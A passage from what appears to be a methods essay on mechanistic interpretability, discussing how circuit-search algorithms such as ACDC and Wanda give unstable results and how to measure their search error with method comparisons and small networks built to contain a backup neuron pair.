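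Some searches appear stable only because they always make an arbitrary choice in the same way. ACDC, an algorithm that removes unimportant connections one by one, normally goes through the attention heads of a layer in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues varied this order, the resulting circuits averaged 353 connections but had only 174 in common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends keeping the parts that appear in most runs, which can remove some of this noise. The results for Wanda show why the parts kept this way still have to pass an ablation test as a group.

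Comparing several search methods gives a lower bound on the error of every method except the best. Tuning should count toward each method's budget, and the comparison should include random search, which beat two more elaborate methods in Hase and colleagues' test on short sentences. The methods should also rely on different kinds of structure. Leave-one-out, greedy search and narrow beams can all miss the same backup pair, so their agreement adds little evidence. Backward elimination or a test that restores groups of neurons would be a better addition.

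A researcher can compute the search error exactly only when the best answer is known. Yavuz's tables give the best answer for pools of twelve neurons in real language models, but those pools favour neurons that matter when removed alone. A small network built to contain a backup pair would test the case those pools are likely to leave out. If a search misses the pair in that network, a null result from the same search in a larger model is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. A search that finds the pair may still fail in a larger model, which has far more neurons to choose from and may stop working when many are removed at once.
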